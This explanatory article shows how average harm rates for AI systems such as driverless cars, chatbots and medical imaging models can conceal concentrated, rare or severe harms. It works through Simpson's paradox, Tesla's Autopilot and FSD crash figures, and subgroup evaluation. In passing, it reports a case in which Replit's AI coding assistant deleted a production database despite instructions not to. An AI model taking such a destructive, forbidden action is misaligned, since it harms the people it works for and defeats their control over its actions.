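# When average safety metrics hide rare or concentrated harms from AI systems

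## What an average harm rate measures

An average harm rate is the number of harms a system causes divided by how much people use it. A familiar example is road deaths per mile driven. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports 39,345 deaths on United States roads in 2024 over 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. In 1976 there were 44,525 deaths, or 3.35 per 100 million miles. Deaths fell by about 12% between those years, but the risk per mile fell by almost two thirds, which the death counts alone don't show.

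Developers and regulators use average harm rates for AI systems, such as crashes per million miles for driverless cars and unsafe answers per thousand test questions for the language models behind chatbots. A low rate means little recorded harm for a given amount of use, but it doesn't measure how that harm is distributed across people or situations. An AI system can therefore cause less harm per mile, conversation or decision than whatever it replaces and still be more dangerous for some people or in some situations.

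### The parts of a rate

An average harm rate depends on what counts as a harm, what measure of use the count is divided by, and which period and population are covered. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws on epidemiology to combine these choices into one question: among which people or conversations, given what opportunity for harm, how many events of which kind occur in what period? Published figures often omit some of this information. For example, *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an "11% hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a falsehood that a language model presents as fact) is rarely reported with an explanation of what it is 11% of, or for whom.

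A crash rate counts only crashes above some threshold of severity. Tesla, explaining how it built a US average for "major" collisions, notes that about 71.7% of the crashes in one federal sample for 2023 involved property damage only. A threshold above property damage would exclude most of those crashes. Comparisons between language models can likewise depend on whether gibberish counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse the request in 14.14% of its answers.

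How an AI system's harm rate compares with the human rate also depends on which estimate of the human rate is used. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) compared with two estimates for human drivers. The fleet's crash rate was about four times the human rate if a human driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and more than eight times if a human driver has a crash every 500,000 miles.

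The amount of use over which someone counts harm is the *exposure*, or, as Mengesha and colleagues define it, "the opportunity for harm to occur". All recorded harms divided by all exposure, with no breakdown, give the *average rate*. For cars the unit of exposure is nearly always the mile: Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, catalogued nearly 20 studies that compare automated driving with a benchmark, and every one used miles. They also cite the test that actuaries apply to a unit of exposure, which should rise in proportion to the expected loss and be easy to obtain and verify. Few units pass the first half of that test cleanly, and the choice between imperfect ones can reverse a verdict. British figures for 1990 to 2000 give an example:

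| Deaths per billion | Journeys | Hours | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |

Flying was almost three times as deadly as driving per journey, but driving was about sixty times as deadly per kilometre. The ranking reverses because flights were much longer. The figures imply an average of about 2,300 kilometres for a flight and 13 for a car journey. The per-kilometre rate is useful for choosing how to cover a fixed distance, while the per-journey rate is useful for estimating the risk of the next flight.

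A chatbot's harm rate can be measured per message, conversation, user or year, among other units. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction causes harm with the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year. If one conversation in a million causes harm, a service that holds ten million conversations a day would cause ten harms a day on average. The risk from one conversation could fairly be called negligible, even though some harm during the year is practically certain.

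In laboratory tests, the exposure consists of questions that the test's designers chose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in real conversations, so the correction widens the gap from about twofold to about sixfold.

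The period matters most when use is growing, because total harm can rise while the harm rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the team's own simulation gives only 59% weight to the explanation that use grew while harm per use fell.

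### Expected loss

Each harm counts equally in all these rates, however severe it is. Most AI safety tests work the same way. Of the 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

*Expected loss* brings severity in. It is the probability-weighted average of harm:

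expected loss = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The sum covers every harmful event E, where P(E) is the event's probability in one unit of exposure and s(E) is its severity. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the same definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product safety standards. The Act does not say how to combine the two. Gasiola and colleagues treat the formula above as the most straightforward reading, though not the best one.

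*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. For example, suppose a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds makes a mistake on 2% of requests. Staff catch nine in ten of these mistakes, and each of the rest costs $50. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $50, or ten cents per request. A second agent makes a tenth as many mistakes and staff catch the same share, but each one they miss costs $500. Its harm rate is a tenth of the first agent's, but its expected loss is also ten cents per request.

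Expected loss is still an average. A third agent could have the same harm rate as the first, but with 999 of every 1,000 harms costing $1 and the remaining one costing $49,001. The mean would again be $50 per harm and the expected loss ten cents per request, although one harm in every 1,000 would account for 98% of the loss. An extreme harm can end up in the "minimal risk" class if its probability is low enough, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot of the approach. They argue that severity comes first in the AI Act, since the Act prohibits some practices however unlikely the damage.

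Srivastava allows multiplying probability by severity only where severity has a real scale, such as money or hours of outage, and would assess a loss of dignity or reputation separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by its severity, using rough weights for low, medium and high. But it leaves the result out of its overall reliability score, because averaging would give a respectable score to a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

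### Rare, concentrated and severe harm

An average can leave out rarity, concentration or severity, and it helps to keep these apart because they call for different measurements.

A *rare harm* has a very low probability per use, regardless of who suffers it. For example, a voice assistant might play the wrong song once in a million requests. This error is trivial, if it counts as harm at all, and could happen to anyone. Rarity alone is a fairly minor concern, mainly that a test of a few thousand requests will probably miss the error.

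A *concentrated harm* occurs much more often in one group or situation than in the rest. For example, a dictation program might garble every fifth sentence from speakers with one regional accent and hardly any from other people. For those speakers the harm is frequent but not severe, since each error wastes only a few seconds. If few users have that accent, the program's average error rate will still be low. The chatbot estimate above may have the same weakness. It treats all conversations alike, whatever the user's age, but Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that most of the high-profile suicides in which people allege a chatbot played a part involve teenagers.

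*Severity* is the size of each loss, and the concern is a few very large losses among many small ones. If a chatbot invents a court ruling in one out of fifty legal answers, whichever lawyer asks, the harm is severe but neither rare nor concentrated. In a plain error rate, an invented ruling counts the same as a wrong date.

There is some evidence that real models can have the same error rate but differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 openly available language models 10,000 factual questions, some of them traps, and scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%. Wang then fitted a curve to each model's worse errors, using one from earthquake statistics that describes how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors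 at least that bad fell by a factor of about 13 for Ministral but only about 4.5 for DeepSeek. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the ranking of the models changed a great deal when Wang scored the answers on a coarser scale. Even so, equal error rates do not establish that two models' errors are equally severe.

Real cases often combine these features. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The loss was severe and presumably rare. Outcomes like that make up the *tail*, the worst part of a distribution.

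### When every count is correct

Harm statistics can also mislead because the counts themselves are wrong, for example when harms are underreported. For 2024, a public database of AI incidents that draws on news reports held two cases matching the self-harm question above, compared with the estimate of 2.4 million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts like these mix up how often people report harm, how much they use the system and how often it does harm.

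Biased measurement can also make an average harm rate misleading. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman observes that Tesla's figure for its driving software leaves out crashes in which a car needed towing but no airbag deployed, while its figure for human drivers includes them. That probably makes the software look safer than it is. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crashes in both figures.

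An average can mislead even when the data behind it are complete and accurate. Suppose a driverless taxi company keeps a perfect log, which shows that five passengers were injured in a million trips. The rate of five per million is correct, but it is the same whether the five were a cross-section of the public or all wheelchair users hurt while boarding. Better record-keeping would not change that, so the company would need to summarize the log differently. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people can measure a quantity consistently and report it accurately, and it can still fail to support the claim they want to make.

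### Why people use averages

The first advantage of an average harm rate is that it tracks total harm, since the rate multiplied by exposure gives the total. If the US road death rate halved and mileage stayed the same, close to 20,000 fewer people would die each year. Anyone who proposes a different measure has to explain why it should sometimes take priority over reducing total harm.

Average harm rates are also simple and need the least data. At the US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive more than 80 million miles for each death. If those miles are split among ten kinds of road, most kinds will show no deaths, whether or not the fleet is safe.

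Breaking results down by subgroup also invites cherry-picking, because a search through subgroups will nearly always turn up an apparent difference. The statistician Richard Peto gave the classic demonstration in *Current misconception 3* (2011), using a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 1,016 in a placebo group of almost the same size, a reduction too large to put down to chance. Peto then reported the results by astrological sign. Aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths against 147 on placebo, and seemed to halve mortality for Capricorns. Peto advised trusting the overall result as a guide to each group, unless researchers had a good reason to expect a difference and had named the group beforehand. An average also leaves some room for choice,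 as the two human baselines for Tesla's robotaxis show, but it gives only one number once the definitions are set.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a 99.9% score is less informative about safety than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Three other measures give more detail about such cases. A *disaggregated rate* is the harm rate for a single group or situation. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. A *scenario-based test* examines how a system behaves in a specified situation, however rarely it occurs in use.

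## How the average can fall while some people's risk rises

The harm rate of an AI system is an average over all the groups of people who use it and all the situations they use it in. If each unit of use belongs to one group, then

R = Σ w_g r_g

Here r_g is the harm rate in group g, w_g is that group's share of the exposure, and R is the average rate. The shares add up to 1. For example, suppose a taxi service causes 2 injuries per million trips by day and 6 per million by night. If a quarter of its trips are at night, its average rate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 per million.

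R can change because the rates change, because the shares change, or both. If a prime marks the later values, the total change is

R′ − R = Σ w_g (r′_g − r_g) + Σ (w′_g − w_g) r′_g

The sum over the changes in rates is the *rate effect*, which is how much the average would have moved if every group had kept its old share of use. The sum over the changes in shares is the *mix shift*. One could instead weight the changes in rates by the new shares and the changes in shares by the old rates, which gives two parts of different sizes but the same total. The old shares are the natural choice for asking what would have happened if people had kept using the system as before.

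A fall in R means only that the two parts add up to less than zero. R can fall while harm gets worse somewhere, because a large group's gain can outweigh a small group's loss, or because use can shift towards safer conditions. R can also fall when a few grave harms replace many minor ones, because it counts every harm equally.

### A large group gains and a small group loses

Suppose a driverless taxi service updates its software. Group A takes 95% of the trips, and group B, perhaps passengers who board by a ramp, takes 5%. Before the update, both groups suffer 10 harms per million trips. Afterward, A's rate is 5 and B's is 40. In a million trips across both groups, A's harms fall from 9.5 to 4.75 and B's rise from 0.5 to 2, so the average falls from 10 to 6.75. The company could truthfully announce that its harm rate had fallen by about a third, even though B's risk has quadrupled and B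 now suffers about 30% of the harms while taking 5% of the trips.

The shares are fixed here, so there is no mix shift, and the average falls whenever

w_A (r_A − r′_A) > w_B (r′_B − r_B)

Each group's change in rate affects the average in proportion to its share of trips. A's share is 19 times B's, so a fall of 5 in A's rate outweighs any rise in B's rate of less than 19 × 5 = 95. The average therefore falls as long as B's rate stays below 105. If B took 1% of the trips, the limit would be 505. With more than two groups, the average falls if the gains, weighted by share, outweigh the weighted losses.

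The average does limit each group's rate to at most R / w_g, because at any higher rate that group alone would suffer more than the total harm. Someone who knew only the new average of 6.75 and the two groups' shares could conclude that A's rate was at most 7.1 and B's at most 135. This limit is useful for a large group but nearly useless for a small one.

A *risk transfer* occurs when one group's risk rises while total risk falls. The update may have made one kind of trip safer and another more dangerous, without literally moving any risk from A to B. Whether a lower total can justify this is an ethical question that we can't answer with arithmetic.

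### Use shifts towards safer conditions

When the shares can change too, the average can fall even if the rate rises in every group. Suppose a driver-assistance system has the following crash rates per million miles, before and after an update:

| | Rate before | Rate after | Share of miles before | Share of miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 1.2 | 30% | 90% |
| City | 5 | 6 | 70% | 10% |
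| Average | 3.8 | 1.68 | | |

The system's crash rate has risen by 20% on both kinds of road, yet its average crash rate has fallen by more than half. The rate effect is +0.76, but the mix shift is −2.88 because most of the miles have moved to roads where crashes are rarer. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

The average can fall while every group's rate rises only if the groups' shares change. If the shares stay fixed, the mix shift is zero and the change in the average is Σ w_g (r′_g − r_g). No share is negative and at least one is positive, so if every rate rises, the sum is positive and the average rises too.

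However, a change in the shares can lower the average only if at least one new rate is below the old average, because the new average lies between the lowest and highest new rates. Here the new motorway rate of 1.2 is far below the old average of 3.8, so the motorway share would only have had to rise from 30% to 46% to hide the 20% deterioration completely.

The effect of a mix shift on people depends on why the shares changed. If the same drivers moved their miles from city streets to motorways, they have fewer crashes, although not because of the software. If the company instead gained many new customers who drive on motorways, every existing customer who drives as before has a 20% higher crash risk.

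The same arithmetic applies when comparing two systems at one time, with w and r for human driving and w′ and r′ for automated driving. If people use an automated system mainly on motorways, it can have a lower average crash rate than manual driving even if its crash rate is higher on every kind of road.

### Grave harms replace minor ones

Every trip carries some risk of a minor harm and some risk of a grave one, so the two risks don't need to be weighted by shares of trips. The harm rate is their sum, and it falls as long as the system prevents more minor harms than it adds grave ones.

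Suppose a shuttle service causes 200 minor injuries and one grave injury per million trips, and each minor injury costs $1,000 and each grave one $100,000. New software brakes more gently but occasionally misjudges a junction at speed, so minor injuries fall to 50 and grave injuries rise to two. The harm rate falls by 74%, from 201 to 52 per million trips, and expected loss falls from 30 cents to 25 cents per trip. But a passenger's risk of grave injury has doubled. If there were three grave injuries instead of two, the harm rate would still fall by 74%, but expected loss would rise to 35 cents. Weighting by severity therefore detects some shifts from minor to grave injuries, but not all.

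Crashes on different roads show a similar pattern. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses records from a study that filmed 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. The drivers had 955 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 3,231 on other roads. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the rates were 29 and 26. Freeways had 70% fewer crashes per mile, but no fewer of these serious ones. The airbag comparison is very uncertain, though, because the sample included only about nine such crashes.

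### Goodall's reanalysis of Tesla's Autopilot figures

Goodall mainly examines a mix shift in published safety figures. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Each quarter from 2018, Tesla published the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on and with the driver in control. From July 2018 to March 2021, Teslas averaged about 28 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, averaged about 49, so Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower.

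Tesla did not publish the number of crashes or miles, or the types of road, so Goodall took the road mix from an unpublished MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. The cars had covered 323,384 miles, many of them around Boston. About 93% of the Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of the manual miles. Goodall treated those roads as freeways. Studies of similar systems in Cadillacs, Volvos and Range Rovers found that drivers use them about as heavily on freeways.

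The calculation also depended on how much crash risk differed between the two kinds of road. In the study of 3,500 drivers, crashes serious enough to report to the police were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot.

The adjustment then takes two steps. In the first quarter of 2021 Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If its freeway rate was f, its rate elsewhere was 2.01f, and so

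23.9 = 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f

This gives f = 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then recombined the two rates using the road mix of the 3,500 drivers, who drove 28% of their miles on freeways. The result is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6. The same steps raise the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles already had almost that mix. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%.

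Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment shrinks Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual rate. So most of the published advantage came from where drivers used Autopilot, although on these figures Autopilot still had the lower overall rate after adjustment.

The 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. At any ratio above about 2.3, Autopilot would come out worse than manual driving. Goodall calculated the ratio from a fairly broad class of crashes, whereas Tesla counts only those in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys. The nine or so airbag crashes in Goodall's sample give a ratio slightly below 1, which would leave Autopilot's advantage at 47%. Tesla has since published its own figures by road type in *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports its application for approval in Europe.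 Its figures for manual driving in 2025 imply a ratio of about 3.5. With that ratio in Goodall's formula, Autopilot would have had about a third more crashes than manual driving on the same mix of roads. Tesla's definition of a highway differs from Goodall's and its figures are several years newer, so the data don't settle whether Autopilot was more or less dangerous than manual driving.

The method also can't detect whether Autopilot is unusually bad on city streets, because Goodall assumed the same ratio of crash rates between road types for Autopilot as for human drivers. A mix shift can also remain within a road type, since drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier moments than staying in lane.

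Goodall made a separate correction for age. Drivers under 25 crash far more often than average, and they make up 12% of licensed drivers but under 1% of Tesla owners. Adjusting for this raises Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. The correction applies to both Autopilot and manual driving, so it doesn't show that Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver.

The versions of the paper also label the technology differently. The abstract of Goodall's manuscript describes a comparison of Level 2 with Level 3 automation, while the published abstract correctly has Level 1 and Level 2. Autopilot is Level 2, which means the driver must supervise at all times, and Goodall classes the active safety features as Level 1. A Level 3 system can drive without constant supervision in some conditions.

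### Tesla's later figures

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared the old figures with the new. Over eleven quarters, the two original categories had averaged 48.7 and 69.7 crashes per 100 million miles, while the merged category averaged 71.3. Merging alone cannot explain the new figure, because a weighted average must lie between the rates that go into it.

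Tesla said that it had also removed duplicate crashes, invalid mileage and crashes in which no restraint deployed. Even in a quarter when the merged rate did lie between the old ones, it implied that 86% of manual miles were driven without active safety features. Yet automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive in recent Teslas. Goodall could not find an explanation that fitted. The changes increased Autopilot's apparent advantage in those quarters from 43% to 62%.

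The gap was even wider by early 2025, when Tesla reported one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.51 million without, according to InsideEVs. Electrek (2025) objected that people use Autopilot mainly on highways, while the federal average that Tesla also cites covers all roads.

That summer Tesla's finance chief claimed that a car on Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer. FSD is Tesla's more advanced system, which also handles city streets but still needs a supervising driver. Reuters (2026) found that the mismatch Koopman had pointed out, between airbag crashes and towed cars, had inflated the figure threefold. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator NHTSA, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle.

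Even that comparison is distorted by differences in vehicle age and road type. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla had also pooled FSD with Autopilot, which added many easy highway miles. It dropped Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and then claimed that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver, still using the mismatched definitions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of automated driving, notes that other companies' disclosures also generally use average human driving as the benchmark, not matched vehicles or drivers. It says early users will probably favour easier roads and better weather.

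Separate benchmarks for each type of road remove part of the problem. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, calculated them for freeways and surface streets in several American cities. Tesla has also separated highways from other roads since November 2025, which Koopman calls a good start. But Tesla estimated the "U.S. average" for each type of road. Federal data had no suitable breakdown, so Tesla divided up the national rate according to the crash pattern in its own manually driven cars. If other vehicles' crashes follow a different pattern, the two baselines are wrong.

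Koopman argues that the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to turn FSD on is with a similar Tesla under manual control. On Tesla's headline figures that cuts the advantage to 1.8 times, before any correction for easier miles. The European dashboard allows a closer look. It gives major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, per million miles in North America from January to October 2025:

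| Road type | Manual: share of miles | FSD: share of miles | Manual: collision rate | FSD: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45.7% | 63.1% | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Arterial | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.459 | 0.144 |
| Urban collector | 33.0% | 22.1% | 0.760 | 0.383 |
| Local access | 11.3% | 4.3% | 0.999 | 0.597 |

(Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors carry slower traffic within a town.) Across all roads, FSD's rate is 0.20 and the manual rate is 0.51, so FSD's is 61% lower. If FSD had the same road mix as manual driving, its rate would be 0.26, or 48% lower. The road mix therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap. FSD's advantage appears on all four types of road, and most of it remains after the correction, unlike Autopilot's advantage in Goodall's analysis.

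The difference between the FSD and manual figures may still not be caused by the software. Tesla acknowledges that the figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation, all of which affect when people turn FSD on. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which would leave some of the hardest driving to the human. The FSD figures cover only cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, while the manual figures cover all Teslas with active safety features.

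The dashboard also contains a possible case of one rate rising while the average falls. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's average rate fell from 0.25 to 0.20 major collisions per million miles, but its highway rate rose by 17%. That rise could easily be chance, because the 2024 highway figure is based on just 29 collisions. Tesla says manual driving also got worse on highways. Its statistical model shows a 4.6% rise for manually driven cars with active safety features, but that could also be chance, and the raw rate in the same tables fell by 0.8%.

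Highways fell from 68% of FSD's miles to 63% in that period, which on its own would have raised its average collision rate. FSD therefore improved more within road types than the average suggests. The shift away from highways has continued. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 collision rates, this change alone would raise FSD's average by about 7%, even if the software performed as before on each type of road.

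Nobody outside Tesla can check these rates against independent data. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report crashes that involve driver-assistance systems, but not how far the cars travel. In a letter released in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to collect mileage, road type and crash severity as well (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

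## Breaking the rate down by group and situation

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines *disaggregated evaluation* as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. To calculate a harm rate for each group, the evaluator divides the group's harms by that group's own exposure. The same method works for situations such as night driving, and for crash rates by city or type of collision.

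### Choosing groups, errors and exposure

The result of a breakdown depends on which groups the evaluator picks. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compares three image models on patients with different skin tones. With three bands of skin tone, the gap between the best and worst bands in the share of true cases caught ranged from 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. With six bands, it ranged from 20 to 35 points. Part of that increase comes from using more bands. Each band's rate is an average, so splitting a band can't narrow the gap, and rates for smaller bands are noisier.

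Error rates can also be higher for a combination of groups than for each group separately. The best-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing test set and 4.4% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from portraits of members of six parliaments.

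Gender Shades is now mainly of historical interest because, according to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that it led the companies to address the disparities. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition, a different task, and found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. But NIST noted that differences in the time between the two photographs of each person might explain the gap.

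The evaluator also has to choose which type of error to measure. If a face-recognition system controls an office door, a false match lets in a stranger, which harms the employer, while a missed match locks out an employee. Breaking down one error rate by group won't reveal a disparity in the other. A gap between groups can also look small as a difference but large as a ratio. Barocas and colleagues give the example of missed-match rates of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people, which differ by nine percentage points, or a factor of ten.

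The hardest choice is often how to measure exposure, because the natural unit may not split by group. Nobody can sort a car's mileage into miles driven near children and miles driven near adults, so tests of pedestrian detection divide the number of pedestrians missed by the number shown in a set of photographs. This gives the chance that the system misses a child who is there, which is useful, but it doesn't measure how often cars hit children.

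### When every reported group improves

Some people may be worse off even when a developer publishes a breakdown in which every group's harm rate has fallen. The breakdown rules this out only if several other things are also true.

A breakdown by group would have to include everyone. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on the records of 50,000 British women but excluded the 8.7% whose scans the AI could not handle, for example because of breast implants. In practice, two humans would still read those women's scans, so the exclusion is reasonable, but the study's subgroup results don't apply to them.

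The rate would also have to count every harm that matters. A screening program, for example, could miss fewer cancers in every group while recalling more healthy women for further tests. And the fall in the rate would have to be real rather than due to chance, which is hard to establish for small groups.

Even if all of this holds, some people within an improving group may be worse off. A group's rate can fall while a subgroup's rate rises, for the same reasons that the overall average can fall while one group's rate rises.

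*Hidden stratification* means that a category in the data contains distinct subsets that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found an example in a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, which they describe in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The model had an overall AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images by whether the patient had a drain, and found that the model scored 0.94 on patients with one and 0.77 on those without.

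About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which meant the patient was already being treated, so treated cases dominated the average. The model did worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

The study compared subgroups at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's risk rose. But an update could raise the risk for one subgroup while the average improves. Suppose it raises the share of collapsed lungs caught from 80% to 90% in patients with a drain and lowers it from 60% to 40% in those without one. With the same 80/20 mix, the overall share caught rises from 76% to 80%, so a report on "patients with collapsed lungs" would show an improvement.

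Reporting more groups doesn't necessarily help. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that gives a positive label to black men and white women and to nobody else. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it labels half of each race and half of each gender positive, and so looks even-handed on both. The same pattern can defeat a claim about improvement. Suppose a system used to harm 6% of people in all four combinations, and its harm rates are now as follows:

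| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| White | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The rate has fallen from 6% to 5% for men, women, black people and white people. Everyone belongs to two of these groups, but the risk has risen from 6% to 10% for half of these people.

That example is deliberately extreme, but milder versions occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes a 2019 follow-up by Kearns's team, which found that common methods for making models fair often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial disparities for combinations of them.

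Evaluators can't solve this by splitting groups indefinitely. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the people it got wrong, if evaluators can define that group after seeing the errors. Groups also become too small to measure long before they are split that finely.

### How little a small group can show

Suppose a driverless taxi service has 400 injuries in 100 million trips, or 4 per million. The 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) is about 3.6 to 4.4 per million, so the average rate is estimated fairly precisely.

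Suppose passengers who use wheelchairs make 1% of the trips. They also had 4 injuries in their million trips, so their rate appears to equal the average. But the 95% interval for a count of 4 runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so their true risk could be anywhere from about a quarter of the average to two and a half times it. Even if their risk were double the average, at 8 per million, there would be a one in ten chance of seeing four injuries or fewer.

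When seven or fewer events occur and that matches the expected number, the interval includes both half and double the expected rate. Excluding both takes twelve events, which here means 3 million trips by wheelchair users out of 300 million trips overall. Comparing the group with its own past is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. With four injuries before an update and four after, the interval for the change runs from roughly a quarter to four times the old risk.

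Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Combining age, race and gender produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop groups this small or merge them into "other", which hides results for the people the breakdown was supposed to reveal.

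### False alarms and pooling

Breaking results into many groups also produces false alarms. If a system treats 32 groups identically and an evaluator tests each at the usual 5% level, there is an 81% chance that at least one will look different. For the same reason, Peto's aspirin trial showed no benefit for patients born under two of the star signs.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each group, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. That makes real problems harder to find. In the taxi example, nine injuries among wheelchair users would be enough to raise an alarm if they were the only group tested. With 32 groups, it would take 13. If their risk had doubled, this stricter threshold would cut the chance of an alarm from 41% to 6%.

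Pooling is a less wasteful approach, in which each group's estimate borrows information from the others. In the simplest version,

estimate = m + k(z − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here z is the group's observed rate, m is the average over all groups, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. The term σ²/n is the variance in z from having only n cases. A small group has a small k, so its estimate stays close to m.

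Suppose a model's average error rate is 20% and the true rates of different groups typically differ from it by about 5 points. If the model makes three errors on a group of six people, the group's raw error rate is 50%, but k, the weight given to that raw rate, is only 0.09, and the pooled estimate is 23%. If it makes 300 errors on a group of 600, k is 0.90 and the estimate is 47%.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more elaborate version called structured regression. Their estimate for Hispanic women over 80 uses data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80, along with clinical information such as recent hospital visits. The model also has a separate term for each exact combination of traits, so a group's estimate can differ from what those traits would predict separately. A penalty shrinks all the terms towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns each group's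 raw rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The team chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

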